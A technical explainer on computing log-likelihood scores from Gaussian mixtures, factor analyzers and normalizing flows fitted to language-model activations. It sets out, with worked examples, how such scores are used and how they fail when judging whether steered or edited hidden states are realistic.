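# Likelihood scores from density models of neural activations: how to compute them and how they fail

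## What a likelihood score for hidden states is meant to measure

A density model of neural activations is a statistical model of the internal states that a neural network passes through as it works. Once fitted to a large sample of those states, it gives any other state a number, the log-likelihood, which should be high for states like those in the sample and low for states unlike them. This number is useful to researchers who alter a network's internal state, let the network carry on from there, and use the output to draw conclusions about how the network works. Those conclusions are only safe if the network could have reached the altered state by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that experimenters often leave this assumption untested.

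An activation, or hidden state, is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer, for one input or for one token (a word or piece of a word). In the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama, this vector has 4,096 entries, so each hidden state is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Transformers, the design behind most language models, keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the stream. If the stream holds (1.0, −2.0) and a layer computes (0.3, 0.5), the next layer receives (1.3, −1.5).

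### Two ways to edit a hidden state

A concept edit is a deliberate change to a hidden state that aims to alter one concept. The simplest kind adds a fixed vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this to make the open language model OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic. They had the model continue stories about a character called Alex, who in half the prompts agrees with everybody and in the other half values honesty. A second model acted as judge and kept only the coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The researchers then averaged the residual stream over each group's generated tokens and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector v, which they added at layer 16 while the model wrote new text:

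h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the average length of a hidden state at that layer, and c sets the strength of the edit. With c = 0.5, the edit added a vector half as long as a typical state. Judged sycophancy rose by as much as 42.5 points on a 100-point scale, while random vectors of the same length mostly lowered it. This change in behaviour doesn't show whether OLMo ever reaches such a state without the edit.

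The other kind of edit works through a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a hidden state. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an image classifier that takes a grizzly bear for an otter. A user corrects the concepts, say by marking the animal as fierce and not timid, and an optimizer looks for a new hidden state z′ that minimizes

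λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The first term is the probe's error. L measures the mismatch between q(z′), the probe's prediction from the new state, and c′, the list of concept values the user wants. The second term is the distance from the original state z. The rest of the network then computes its answer from z′, ideally "grizzly bear" this time. Laguna and colleagues envision doctors correcting the findings behind a chest X-ray classifier's diagnosis in the same way. The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. A high λ brings the probe's output closer to c′ but allows z′ to be further from z. In their synthetic test, a high λ moved z′ outside the region where most real states lie.

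Steering involves the same trade-off. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how larger steering vectors push states off-manifold (away from the region that real inputs reach) and how the text then degrades. In one example, the steered model keeps repeating "the determination of the method".

A likelihood score is meant to measure how densely real hidden states, the ones prompts produce, lie around an edited one. Asking whether any prompt produces exactly the edited state is too strict a test of realism, because even a real state shifted by a millionth in a random direction would fail it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions about the network, a steered state has zero probability of exactly matching a real one. A model's vocabulary is finite, so its possible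 prompts form a countable set. Each prompt gives one point per token, so the real states are also a countable set, which has zero volume. The proof covers the difference-of-averages vectors that people use in practice. Density is the natural measure of closeness to real states, but using it means treating a countable set of points as if it were a continuous distribution.

### Density, log-likelihood and AUROC

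A density is probability per unit of length, so unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a density of about 0.40 at zero. The probability of drawing exactly zero is 0, and the probability of landing in an interval of width 0.01 around zero is about 0.40 × 0.01, or 0.004. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the density at zero rises to about 4.

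The log-likelihood of a point is the logarithm of the density that a fitted model assigns to it, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. On the wider of those two curves, the log-likelihood is −0.92 nats at 0 and −2.92 nats at 2. The gap of 2 nats means that the density at 0 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as high. The magnitudes grow with the number of dimensions. For a model that puts a standard bell curve on each of 4,096 coordinates, the log-likelihood at the centre is −3,764 nats.

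The absolute value of a log-likelihood means little because it depends on the units of the activations. Halving every activation in a 4,096-dimensional state space adds 4,096 × ln 2 ≈ 2,839 nats to the log-likelihood of every state. This doesn't change the ranking of states, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) plots a one-dimensional example in which the point 0.5 has a higher density than the point 2 before a transformation and a lower density after it, even though the transformation preserves the order of the points. A log-likelihood therefore depends on the choice of coordinates and has to be compared with the scores of real states.

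Suppose someone fits a model to layer-16 states from English web pages. States from other English web pages are in-distribution, meaning they come from the distribution the model was meant to capture. States from computer code or from a steered run are out-of-distribution, or foreign for short.

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random in-distribution point as more normal than a random out-of-distribution one. If three real states have log-likelihoods of −5,790, −5,810 and −5,850, and two edited states have −5,840 and −5,990, the real state scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank out-of-distribution points as more normal than in-distribution ones.

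### Bishop's proposal and when it is right

Christopher Bishop proposed low density as a warning sign in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). A network in routine use will receive inputs that differ from its training data, and its outputs on them may be unreliable. Bishop's test case was a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) traces a single-threshold rule back to this work: fit a density to the training inputs and flag any new input whose log-likelihood falls below the threshold. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, also from 1994, applied a similar rule to medical signals.

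Why should low density be the right thing to look for? According to Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Bishop saw the task as a choice between two densities, one for real inputs and one for foreign inputs. For a choice between two known densities, statistics has had the best answer since 1933, in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The best score is the likelihood ratio

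r(x) = p_foreign(x) / p_real(x)

and a detector should flag the points where it is high.

A detector has to choose which region of space to flag. Each small patch it flags adds false alarms in proportion to p_real there and detections in proportion to p_foreign. If the detector may flag at most 5% of real points, it should choose the patches with the most detections per false alarm, which are those with the highest ratio p_foreign/p_real. The same ordering of patches is best for a limit of 1% or 20%. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) states the lemma this way, with the ratio catching the largest share of foreign points at every false-alarm rate. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, so a score that is best at every point on the curve also has the best AUROC.

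Bishop could not know p_foreign and assumed it was constant. The ratio p_foreign(x)/p_real(x) then rises as p_real(x) falls, so ranking points by low density gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio. Bishop's conclusion was about the single decision that minimizes expected errors. Järve and colleagues extend it to AUROC, which depends only on the order of the points. They show that low density achieves the best possible AUROC whenever foreign points are uniform over the region that real points occupy.

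The derivation also shows that the argument holds under slightly weaker conditions than a uniform foreign density. The foreign density must be the same at all points with the same real density, and the ratio of foreign to real density must fall as the real density rises. A bell curve with standard deviation 2 meets both conditions against a real curve with standard deviation 1, although it is far from flat. In this example, low real density is the best possible score, with an AUROC of 0.70.

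The low-density rule can fail even when the model has learned the real distribution perfectly. Suppose real points still follow the standard curve, but the foreign curve is narrow instead. Zhang and Wischik use this example, and *FLatS* (2023) works through a version with a standard deviation of 0.1. Foreign points cluster around zero, where the real density peaks, so their average log-likelihood is −0.92 nats, against −1.42 for real points. The foreign density at zero is ten times the real density, so a point is most likely to be foreign exactly where the real density is highest. The low-density rule has an AUROC of 0.06, while the likelihood ratio has an AUROC of 0.94 on the same data. The rule fails because it assumes that foreign points lie where the real density is low.

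Scott and Blanchard (2009) warned in *Novelty detection* that such detectors can do "arbitrarily poorly" when foreign points are far from uniform and overlap with the real ones. They regarded the favourable case as extremely unlikely. Järve and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that some change of coordinates might always make the foreign points uniform. That may be true, but finding those coordinates seems to require knowing the foreign density, in which case one could compute the ratio directly.

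### Concept edits are not uniformly spread

Edited hidden states are very far from uniformly distributed, because each one starts from a real state. Adding a steering vector shifts all the real states by the same amount in the same direction. A probe-driven edit is even more confined. With a linear probe for one concept and Euclidean distance, the best z′ lies on the line through z in the direction of the probe's weights, and the distance term keeps it close to z.

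A toy calculation shows roughly how this affects the score. Suppose real states have 4,096 independent coordinates, each following a standard normal distribution, and the edit adds a vector of length 3. The likelihood ratio then depends only on how far a state lies along the steering direction, and its AUROC is 0.98. Low density depends on the distance from the centre in all 4,096 directions, and ordinary variation in the other 4,095 hides most of the shift. Its AUROC is 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. If the vector's length is 32, half the typical length of a state, as in the sycophancy experiment, both AUROCs are close to 1. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures won't carry over, but a likelihood score is probably still more trustworthy for large edits than for small ones.

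Unlike Bishop, someone who edits hidden states can generate as many foreign examples as they need. They could train a classifier to tell edited states from real ones and so estimate the likelihood ratio directly. For one fixed edit, this should detect edited states better than any density. But the ratio changes with the steering vector, the layer and the strength, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma covers only one specified alternative at a time. When there are many alternatives, no single score is best against all of them. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) makes this point about the search for unknown particles in physics. A density fitted only to real states at least scores every edit by the same standard.

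Passing a likelihood test is weaker evidence that a hidden state is normal than failing it is that the state is abnormal. *Outlier detection with partial information* (D'Alimonte and Cornford, 2007), a study of detecting radioactive releases in monitoring data, found that the standard approach accepts too many points as normal when the outliers' distribution is close to that of the known data. A concept edit that moves a hidden state only a short distance is such a case. A high log-likelihood means that, according to the density model, real states are dense in that part of the space. It doesn't show whether the network would ever produce that particular combination of values.

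Three kinds of model can supply the density. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussians, each with its own centre and spread. A normalizing flow learns a reversible map from activations to simple random noise. It computes an activation's density from the known density of the noise and how much the map stretches or squeezes space at that point. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from activations. Its predictions can be used to compute either a likelihood or a denoising loss, which is its error in predicting the noise added to an activation.

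Deep models of this sort trained on images have often assigned higher likelihood to images from other datasets than to images from their training dataset. The narrow bell curve shows that this can happen even when a model fits its data perfectly, so a good fit alone does not make log-likelihood a sound measure of realism.

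## Collecting activations and fitting a Gaussian mixture

The sample of hidden states used to fit a density model determines which activations it scores as typical. Before fitting, the researcher therefore has to choose the layer, the text to run through the network, and which and how many tokens to keep.

### Choosing the layer and the text

The activations should come from the layer where the edit takes place. A model fitted at one layer is of little use at another, partly because the scale changes. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the length of activation vectors can vary by orders of magnitude between layers, and between places within a layer. If the layer can be chosen freely, one in the middle of the network is a reasonable default. Luo and colleagues used layer 7 of the 1-billion-parameter Llama and layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

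Most large collections of activations come from web text. Luo and colleagues took a billion tokens from FineWeb, a corpus of web pages. *Llama Scope* (2024), which studied Llama-3.1-8B, used SlimPajama and kept that corpus's proportions of web pages, code, books and scientific papers. A broad sample like this is suitable for judging whether the network ever produces a given state. To score edits to a chat model's answers, the sample should contain chats, because otherwise the score will penalise the chat format as well as the edit.

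The number of tokens overstates the amount of information in a sample, because states from the same document are highly correlated. *Llama Scope* therefore shuffles activations from many documents together before training. For evaluation, Luo and colleagues took only one token per document. Storage also limits the sample size. A hundred million states of 4,096 numbers fill about 1.6 terabytes at 32-bit precision, and Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion states from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Luo and colleagues avoided this limit by generating activations during training and discarding them after use.

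The held-out set should consist of whole documents, because the held-out likelihood will be too high if neighbouring tokens end up on both sides of the split. It also helps to have two such sets, one for choosing the model's size and one for computing the scores of real activations, which the scores of edited activations have to match. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 tokens each for validation and calibration and up to 500 million for training.

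### Why the first token is left out

Many language models put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of every document. Luo and colleagues, Lieberum and colleagues, and *Llama Scope* all exclude this token's hidden state, and there are two good reasons to do so.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of entries in the hidden states are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest is about 2,600, while the median entry has a magnitude of 0.2. These large values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. They also barely depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set four of these values to zero, average accuracy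 on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing.

Such values can inflate a fitted Gaussian's standard deviation enough to hide a large edit. Suppose a coordinate equals 2,500 at one token in 1,000 and otherwise varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its overall standard deviation is then about 79. An edit that moves the coordinate by 5 is only about a sixteenth of a standard deviation under a Gaussian fitted to all the tokens, but about ten standard deviations under one fitted without the starting tokens.

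The other reason is that the first token's hidden state can be identical across documents. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so if every document begins with the same special token, that token's hidden state is always the same vector. With documents of 1,000 tokens, one training state in 1,000 is then an exact copy, and a flexible density model can assign arbitrarily high density to that point.

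Leaving out the first token doesn't always remove the outliers. In Mixtral-8x7B, Sun and colleagues also found them at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates them at starting tokens and tokens with little meaning, from the shallow layers through the middle ones. A filter can remove tokens with massive entries, which Sun and colleagues define as entries that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 times the median or more. The resulting score doesn't apply to edits at the filtered tokens. Newer architectures may still have the problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that the same kind of outlier re-emerged in small models inside a separate, protected channel for their answer.

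### Standardising the coordinates

Even ordinary tokens have activations with a few coordinates much larger than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) shows that coordinates with large means and variances can dominate cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are. It proposes standardising each coordinate i by subtracting its mean mᵢ and dividing by its standard deviation sᵢ, as Luo and colleagues also do. Lieberum and colleagues instead divide every vector by one fixed number, which removes differences in scale between layers but not between coordinates.

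Standardising only changes the units, so by itself it doesn't change how states rank by likelihood. It matters because most fitting procedures depend on scale. Without it, the coordinates with the largest values will dominate the clustering, and a single lower limit on variance will be too strict for some coordinates and too loose for others. The means and standard deviations should be computed from the training states and then used to standardise the edited states too.

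### One Gaussian and the Mahalanobis distance

The simplest density for a cloud of activations is a single Gaussian. It has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. For a state x with n coordinates,

ln p(x) = −½ M²(x) − ½ ln det Σ − (n/2) ln 2π

M²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

M is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean measured in units of the data's spread in each direction. Only the first term of ln p(x) depends on x, so the log-likelihood is a constant minus half of M². Ranking states from most to least likely therefore gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest M.

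Take two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.9, and two edits that start from the mean. One adds (1, 1) and the other adds (1, −1). Both have length √2, but their effects on the score are very different:

| Edit | Variance in that direction | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.9 | 2 / 1.9 ≈ 1.05 | −1.5 nats |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 | −11.0 nats |

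The gap is about 9.5 nats, so the density at (1, 1) is about 13,000 times as high. Real states often have both coordinates high or both low, and almost never one high and the other low. Ordinary distance does not account for this correlation.

At 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 100 million states are enough to estimate them quite well. A single Gaussian is therefore an easy baseline to fit. But it can still miss small edits, because log-likelihoods vary widely across real states in so many dimensions. If real states were exactly Gaussian, their log-likelihoods would have a standard deviation of about 45 nats, far more than the gap of 9.5 above.

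### Mixtures

A single Gaussian also fails when states form separate clusters. Suppose half of the points lie around −3 and half around 3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting single Gaussian is centred at 0, in the nearly empty gap, where its log-likelihood is highest, at −2.07 nats. At 3, the centre of one cluster, the log-likelihood is only −2.52 nats. An edit that moved a state from the centre of one cluster halfway to the other would therefore raise its score, even though almost no real states lie there.

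A Gaussian mixture can represent both clusters:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

Each of the K components has its own mean μₖ, covariance Cₖ and weight πₖ, and the weights add up to 1. With one component per cluster, the log-likelihood is −5.42 nats at 0 and −1.61 at 3, which is the right order. The responsibility of component k for a state is the component's share of the density there:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x)

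In this example, the right-hand component has a responsibility of 0.998 at x = 1. Responsibilities show which component fits a state best, but not whether that component fits it well. They add up to 1 even for a state far from every component, so they can't replace the density as a measure of realism.

If the data have class labels, one component per class is a natural choice. A popular detector for image classifiers computes a mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes, then scores an image by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces this detector's uneven performance to the lengths of the activation vectors. Vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian have nearly equal lengths because the variations in their many coordinates average out, but some image models produce vectors with a long tail of lengths.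 In one such model, the detector scored long vectors as abnormal and short ones as normal, whether or not the images came from the training distribution. It often scored plain black images as normal because they produced short vectors.

Müller and Hein rescale every vector to length 1 before fitting, which consistently improved detection across 44 image models. Rescaling is riskier for concept edits because it would hide an edit that only lengthens a state. But the problem it addresses probably affects concept edits too. Adding a steering vector half as long as the state, at right angles to it, lengthens the state by 12%. A low likelihood after such an edit might be due almost entirely to the extra length, so it's worth checking how well length alone separates edited states from real ones.

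Hidden states from running text have no obvious classes, so the components have to come from clustering. Fitting usually starts with k-means, which assigns each state to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats. Expectation–maximization, the classic fitting method, then adjusts all the parameters to raise the likelihood. It alternates between computing each component's responsibility for each state and re-estimating the components from the states, weighted by responsibility. Gepperth (2023), in *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, points out that each step requires a pass through the whole dataset, and uses gradient descent on small batches instead.

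### Factor analyzers

Full covariance matrices become impractical with many components. *Estimating conditional density of missing values using deep Gaussian mixture model* (2020) reports 4.7 million free parameters per component for small colour images, and numerical problems in storing and inverting such matrices. At 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 components would need 8.4 billion covariance parameters, more than Llama-3.1-8B has in total. Components can also have too few states to estimate their covariances. With 100 million states and 32,000 components, the average component gets 3,125 states. A 4,096-dimensional covariance estimated from so few states has zero variance in some directions, so the density formula cannot be evaluated.

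Diagonal covariances take little compute but ignore all correlations. In the two-coordinate example, a diagonal model gives the edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same squared distance of 2, even though one follows the correlation between the coordinates and the other goes against it.

A mixture of factor analyzers lies between these extremes. Within each component, it assumes that a state arises as

x = μₖ + Wₖ z + ε

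Here z is a short vector of R factors, each following a standard normal distribution. Wₖ is a matrix with R columns, called loadings, which turn the factors into movements of the full state. The noise ε is independent in each coordinate and has a diagonal covariance Ψ. The component's covariance is therefore

Cₖ = Wₖ Wₖᵀ + Ψ

The low-rank part of the covariance captures the main directions in which states vary together, and the diagonal part gives each coordinate some variance of its own. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) notes that if each component has its own noise, K components with R factors and n coordinates take about Kn(R + 2) parameters. The number of parameters therefore grows in proportion to the dimension rather than its square. With 10 factors and 4,096 coordinates, each component takes about 49,000 parameters, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance matrix.

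The log-density still needs the inverse and determinant of Cₖ, but two standard matrix identities reduce the work to a small R × R matrix. Dropping the index k,

L = I + Wᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W

ln det C = ln det L + ln det Ψ

C⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹ W L⁻¹ Wᵀ Ψ⁻¹

Ψ is diagonal, so inverting it only means dividing. For a state whose offset from the component's mean is u, the squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

uᵀ Ψ⁻¹ u − (Wᵀ Ψ⁻¹ u)ᵀ L⁻¹ (Wᵀ Ψ⁻¹ u)

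The first term is what the distance would be if all the variation were noise, and the second reduces that distance to account for the variation that the factors can explain.

The earlier example fits this form exactly with one factor, W = (√0.9, √0.9)ᵀ, and a noise variance of 0.1 in each coordinate. Then L = 1 + 1.8/0.1 = 19, and the determinant is 19 × 0.01 = 0.19. Both edits have a noise distance of 20. The factor explains 360/19 ≈ 18.95 of this distance for (1, 1), leaving 1.05, and none of it for (1, −1), which stays at 20.

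Gepperth tested a mixture of factor analyzers as an outlier detector on small images. After training on the handwritten digits 0 to 8, it separated them from the digit 9 with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary Gaussian mixture with the same number of components. On images of clothing, the AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.84. These datasets are simple and the gains are small. Müller and Hein write that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures as add-on detectors had not succeeded at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

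### Mixtures fitted to Llama and Gemma

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of factor analyzers to language model activations, to their knowledge for the first time. They trained 12 mixtures on residual-stream states from about a third and two thirds of the way through Llama-3.1-8B (layers 8 and 22) and Gemma-2-2B (layers 6 and 18). They trained each mixture on 100 million states from The Pile, a large text corpus, and used about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components with 10 factors each. All components in a mixture shared one diagonal noise matrix.

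Initializing the mixture with k-means on a random sample of 4 million states gave the best likelihood. Starting from randomly chosen states was quicker but gave a worse fit, and starting from random numbers left the component means bunched together.

Shafran and colleagues then sampled components and labelled them with a language model, whose labels they had first checked against people's. Some components covered narrow regions, such as the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered broad ones, such as film and television genres, where the loadings separated fantasy from spy stories. Mixtures with more components had more narrow regions, although Llama's regions were still mostly broad with 32,000 components. Neighbouring regions often had related meanings. Among 670 components from the 8,000-component mixtures, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest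 neighbours. So the mixtures picked up real structure in the activations, which is encouraging for their use as densities.

Shafran and colleagues used the mixtures to split hidden states into interpretable parts and to steer, but never tested the likelihood as a realism score. The mixture model can also reconstruct a state from component means and loadings. They list as a limitation that states unlike the training data will have high reconstruction error, because no component fits them. High error on such states would be an advantage for a realism score, but they didn't measure it.

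Their steering method suggests how such a test might go wrong. It moves a state x part of the way towards a component's mean:

x ← (1 − α) x + α μₖ

The strongest edit they tried used α = 0.8, which leaves only 4% of the squared Mahalanobis distance to that component. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical state drawn from a Gaussian component has a squared distance of about 4,096 from its mean. The edited state would therefore score as more normal than a typical member of the component if its squared distance was less than about 102,400 before the edit. Yet this kind of steering didn't make the text more natural. At Gemma's layer 18, its average fluency was 0.85 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.00 for steering along the features of a sparse autoencoder (a model that rebuilds each state from a few learned directions).

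### Signs of a poor fit

The most basic check is to compare the average log-likelihood of the training states with that of the held-out states. A large gap means that the model has memorised details of its training sample. Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, found that adding components or factors quickly leads to overfitting in high dimensions. Their 20-component mixture, fitted to small images of faces, began to overfit when they expanded it to 100 components and kept training it. Edited states should be compared only with held-out states, because the gap would make even an unedited new state look abnormal against the training states. A small gap and a high held-out likelihood do not guarantee good detection. In one comparison on activations, the mixture with the worse fit was the better detector.

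Components can also collapse. If a component's mean sits on a data point and its variance shrinks towards zero, the density there grows without limit, so the likelihood of a Gaussian mixture has no maximum. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) explains that once expectation–maximization comes near such a solution, it moves towards it and diverges extremely fast. In milder cases, the fit settles on a component with a tiny variance and weight, and the likelihood is misleadingly high. Listing each component's weight and smallest variance will usually reveal both problems.

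Held-out likelihood may not reveal collapsed components. If a component has collapsed onto the beginning-of-sequence state, the held-out documents contain the same vector, so their likelihood rises too. Repeated boilerplate at the start of documents could have a similar effect. The shared noise matrix Ψ that Shafran and colleagues used offers some protection, because no component can have less variance than Ψ in any direction, and Ψ has to fit all the data.

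A more direct safeguard is a variance floor, a lower limit on the noise variances. Gepperth sets one by capping the inverse variances, which would otherwise grow without bound for pixels that never change. But the floor determines the score in directions where real states hardly vary. If an edit shifts a state by 0.1 standardised units along such a direction, it lowers the score by 0.5 nats with a floor of 0.01 and by 50 nats with a floor of 0.0001. Anyone using the score should refit the model with the floor ten times higher and ten times lower. If this changes how edited states rank against real ones, the scores mostly reflect the choice of floor.

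## Fitting a normalizing flow and computing its likelihood

A normalizing flow transforms the activations so that a single simple distribution fits them, whereas a Gaussian mixture fits several Gaussians to the activations directly. The flow is a function f that maps an activation x to a vector z = f(x) with the same number of entries. Training adjusts f until these vectors look like draws from the simple distribution, called the base distribution, which is nearly always a standard normal. The function has an exact inverse, so each z corresponds to exactly one activation.

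### The change-of-variables formula

Suppose activations are single numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, and f multiplies them by 10. An interval of width 0.01 around x then maps to an interval of width 0.1 around z. The same activations fall into both intervals, so both hold the same probability. The interval around x is a tenth as wide, so the density at x is ten times the density at z.

For any smooth invertible f in one dimension, the same reasoning gives

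p(x) = p_base(f(x)) · |f′(x)|

With n coordinates, the Jacobian J takes the place of the slope. This is the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which zᵢ changes with xⱼ. Close to x, the flow acts like this matrix, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which it multiplies volumes. In logarithms, the change-of-variables formula is

ln p(x) = ln p_base(f(x)) + ln |det J(x)|

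The first part of the log-likelihood is the base log-density, which for a standard normal base is −½‖z‖² − (n/2) ln 2π and so depends only on the distance of z from the origin. The second part is the volume term, which is positive where the flow expands space and negative where it compresses it. The simplest flow is a single Gaussian, for which f is linear, the length of z is the Mahalanobis distance, and the volume term is the constant −½ ln det Σ.

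Training maximizes the average of ln p(x) over the training activations, and this objective needs both the base log-density and the log-determinant. Without the determinant, a map could achieve a high base density by squeezing every activation towards the origin, without learning anything about the data. *NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014) explains that the determinant exactly counteracts this gain from contracting the data.

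### Coupling layers

The formula is only practical if f is easy to invert and its determinant is quick to compute. Computing the determinant of an arbitrary n × n matrix takes on the order of n³ steps (Fuge, 2025, *Normalizing Flows*), or about 69 billion steps per activation for 4,096 coordinates. Most flows use coupling layers to avoid this computation. The version below comes from *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016).

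The layer splits the activation into two parts, x_a and x_b. It copies x_a unchanged and also feeds it to two neural networks. One network, s, outputs a log-scale for each entry of x_b, and the other, t, outputs a shift:

z_a = x_a

z_b = x_b ⊙ exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. To undo the layer, one reads x_a off the output, runs the two networks again, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale:

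x_b = (z_b − t(z_a)) ⊙ exp(−s(z_a))

This never requires inverting s or t themselves, so they can be as complicated as one likes.

The Jacobian is just as convenient. Each entry of z_a depends only on its own copy in x_a, with slope 1. Each entry of z_b depends on its own entry of x_b, with slope exp(sⱼ), and on all of x_a through the networks. If the coordinates of x_a come first, every entry above the diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the messy derivatives of s and t, which sit below the diagonal, drop out. The volume term of the layer is just the sum of the log-scales:

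ln |det J| = Σⱼ sⱼ(x_a)

One layer leaves part of the activation untouched, so a flow stacks several and changes the split each time. Many flows reorder the coordinates between layers, which doesn't affect volume. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio found that it takes at least three coupling layers for every coordinate to influence every other, and they generally used four. The determinants of successive layers multiply, so their logarithms add up. For K layers and a standard normal base, *NF-VLA* (2026) writes out the total, which with the sign reversed is

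ln p(x) = −½‖z‖² − (n/2) ln 2π + Σₖ ln |det Jₖ|

Here z is the output of the last layer, and each Jₖ is the Jacobian of layer k evaluated at that layer's input. Scoring an activation takes a single pass through the flow.

### One layer by hand

For example, a flow with a single coupling layer might copy x₁ and, when x₁ = 0.5, transform x₂ with a log-scale of 2 and a shift of 0. It maps the two-entry activation (0.5, 0.1) to z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. The base log-density is −½(0.5² + 0.74²) − ln 2π ≈ −2.24. The volume term is 2, so the log-likelihood is about −2.24 + 2 = −0.24.

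Now take the activation (−0.5, 0.1), and suppose that for x₁ = −0.5 both the log-scale and the shift are 0:

| Activation | Base vector | Base log-density | Volume term | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.74) | −2.24 | 2 | −0.24 |
| (−0.5, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.10) | −1.97 | 0 | −1.97 |

The two scores differ on which activation is more normal. In this model, x₂ is centred on zero with a standard deviation of e⁻² ≈ 0.14 when x₁ = 0.5 and 1 when x₁ = −0.5. The base density depends only on the distance from the local centre in standard deviations, which is larger for (0.5, 0.1) even though that point lies in a much denser region.

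Some detectors deliberately take their anomaly score from the base vector z, such as *Multi-Flow* (2025), which looks for faults in industrial products. This may work well, but the score is different from the likelihood, and retraining the flow can change it even when the fit is equally good. Two flows that fit the same distribution perfectly must assign the same log-likelihood to every activation, but with two or more coordinates they can send the same activation to different distances from the origin. Leaving out the volume term is also an easy programming mistake, and the example above is a quick test for it.

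### Fixed and varying volume

The layers in NICE only shift coordinates, so their log-scales are zero and each layer preserves volume. At the end, the flow multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant Sᵢ, so the volume term is Σᵢ ln Sᵢ for every activation. The log-likelihood therefore ranks activations exactly as the base density does, and the disagreement in the table cannot arise. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* (2020) preserves volume less restrictively by making the log-scales within each layer sum to zero, so a layer can stretch some coordinates only by shrinking others.

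Flows in the style of Real NVP let the volume term vary between activations. This makes each layer more flexible, but Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* that it can confound anomaly scores by mixing the two terms of the likelihood. They tested three fault detectors that fit flows to the activations of image networks. Replacing those flows with ones that have a fixed volume term consistently improved detection and made training much more stable.

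A fixed-volume flow with a normal base, however, cannot properly represent activations that form separate clusters, which a mixture represents well. The region where the flow's density exceeds any given level is a deformed ball, which is still connected, so the density has only one peak. It seems worth fitting both kinds of flow. If they rank edited states very differently, the varying volume term may be the reason, and examining the two likelihood terms separately will show whether it is.

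### Size and regularization

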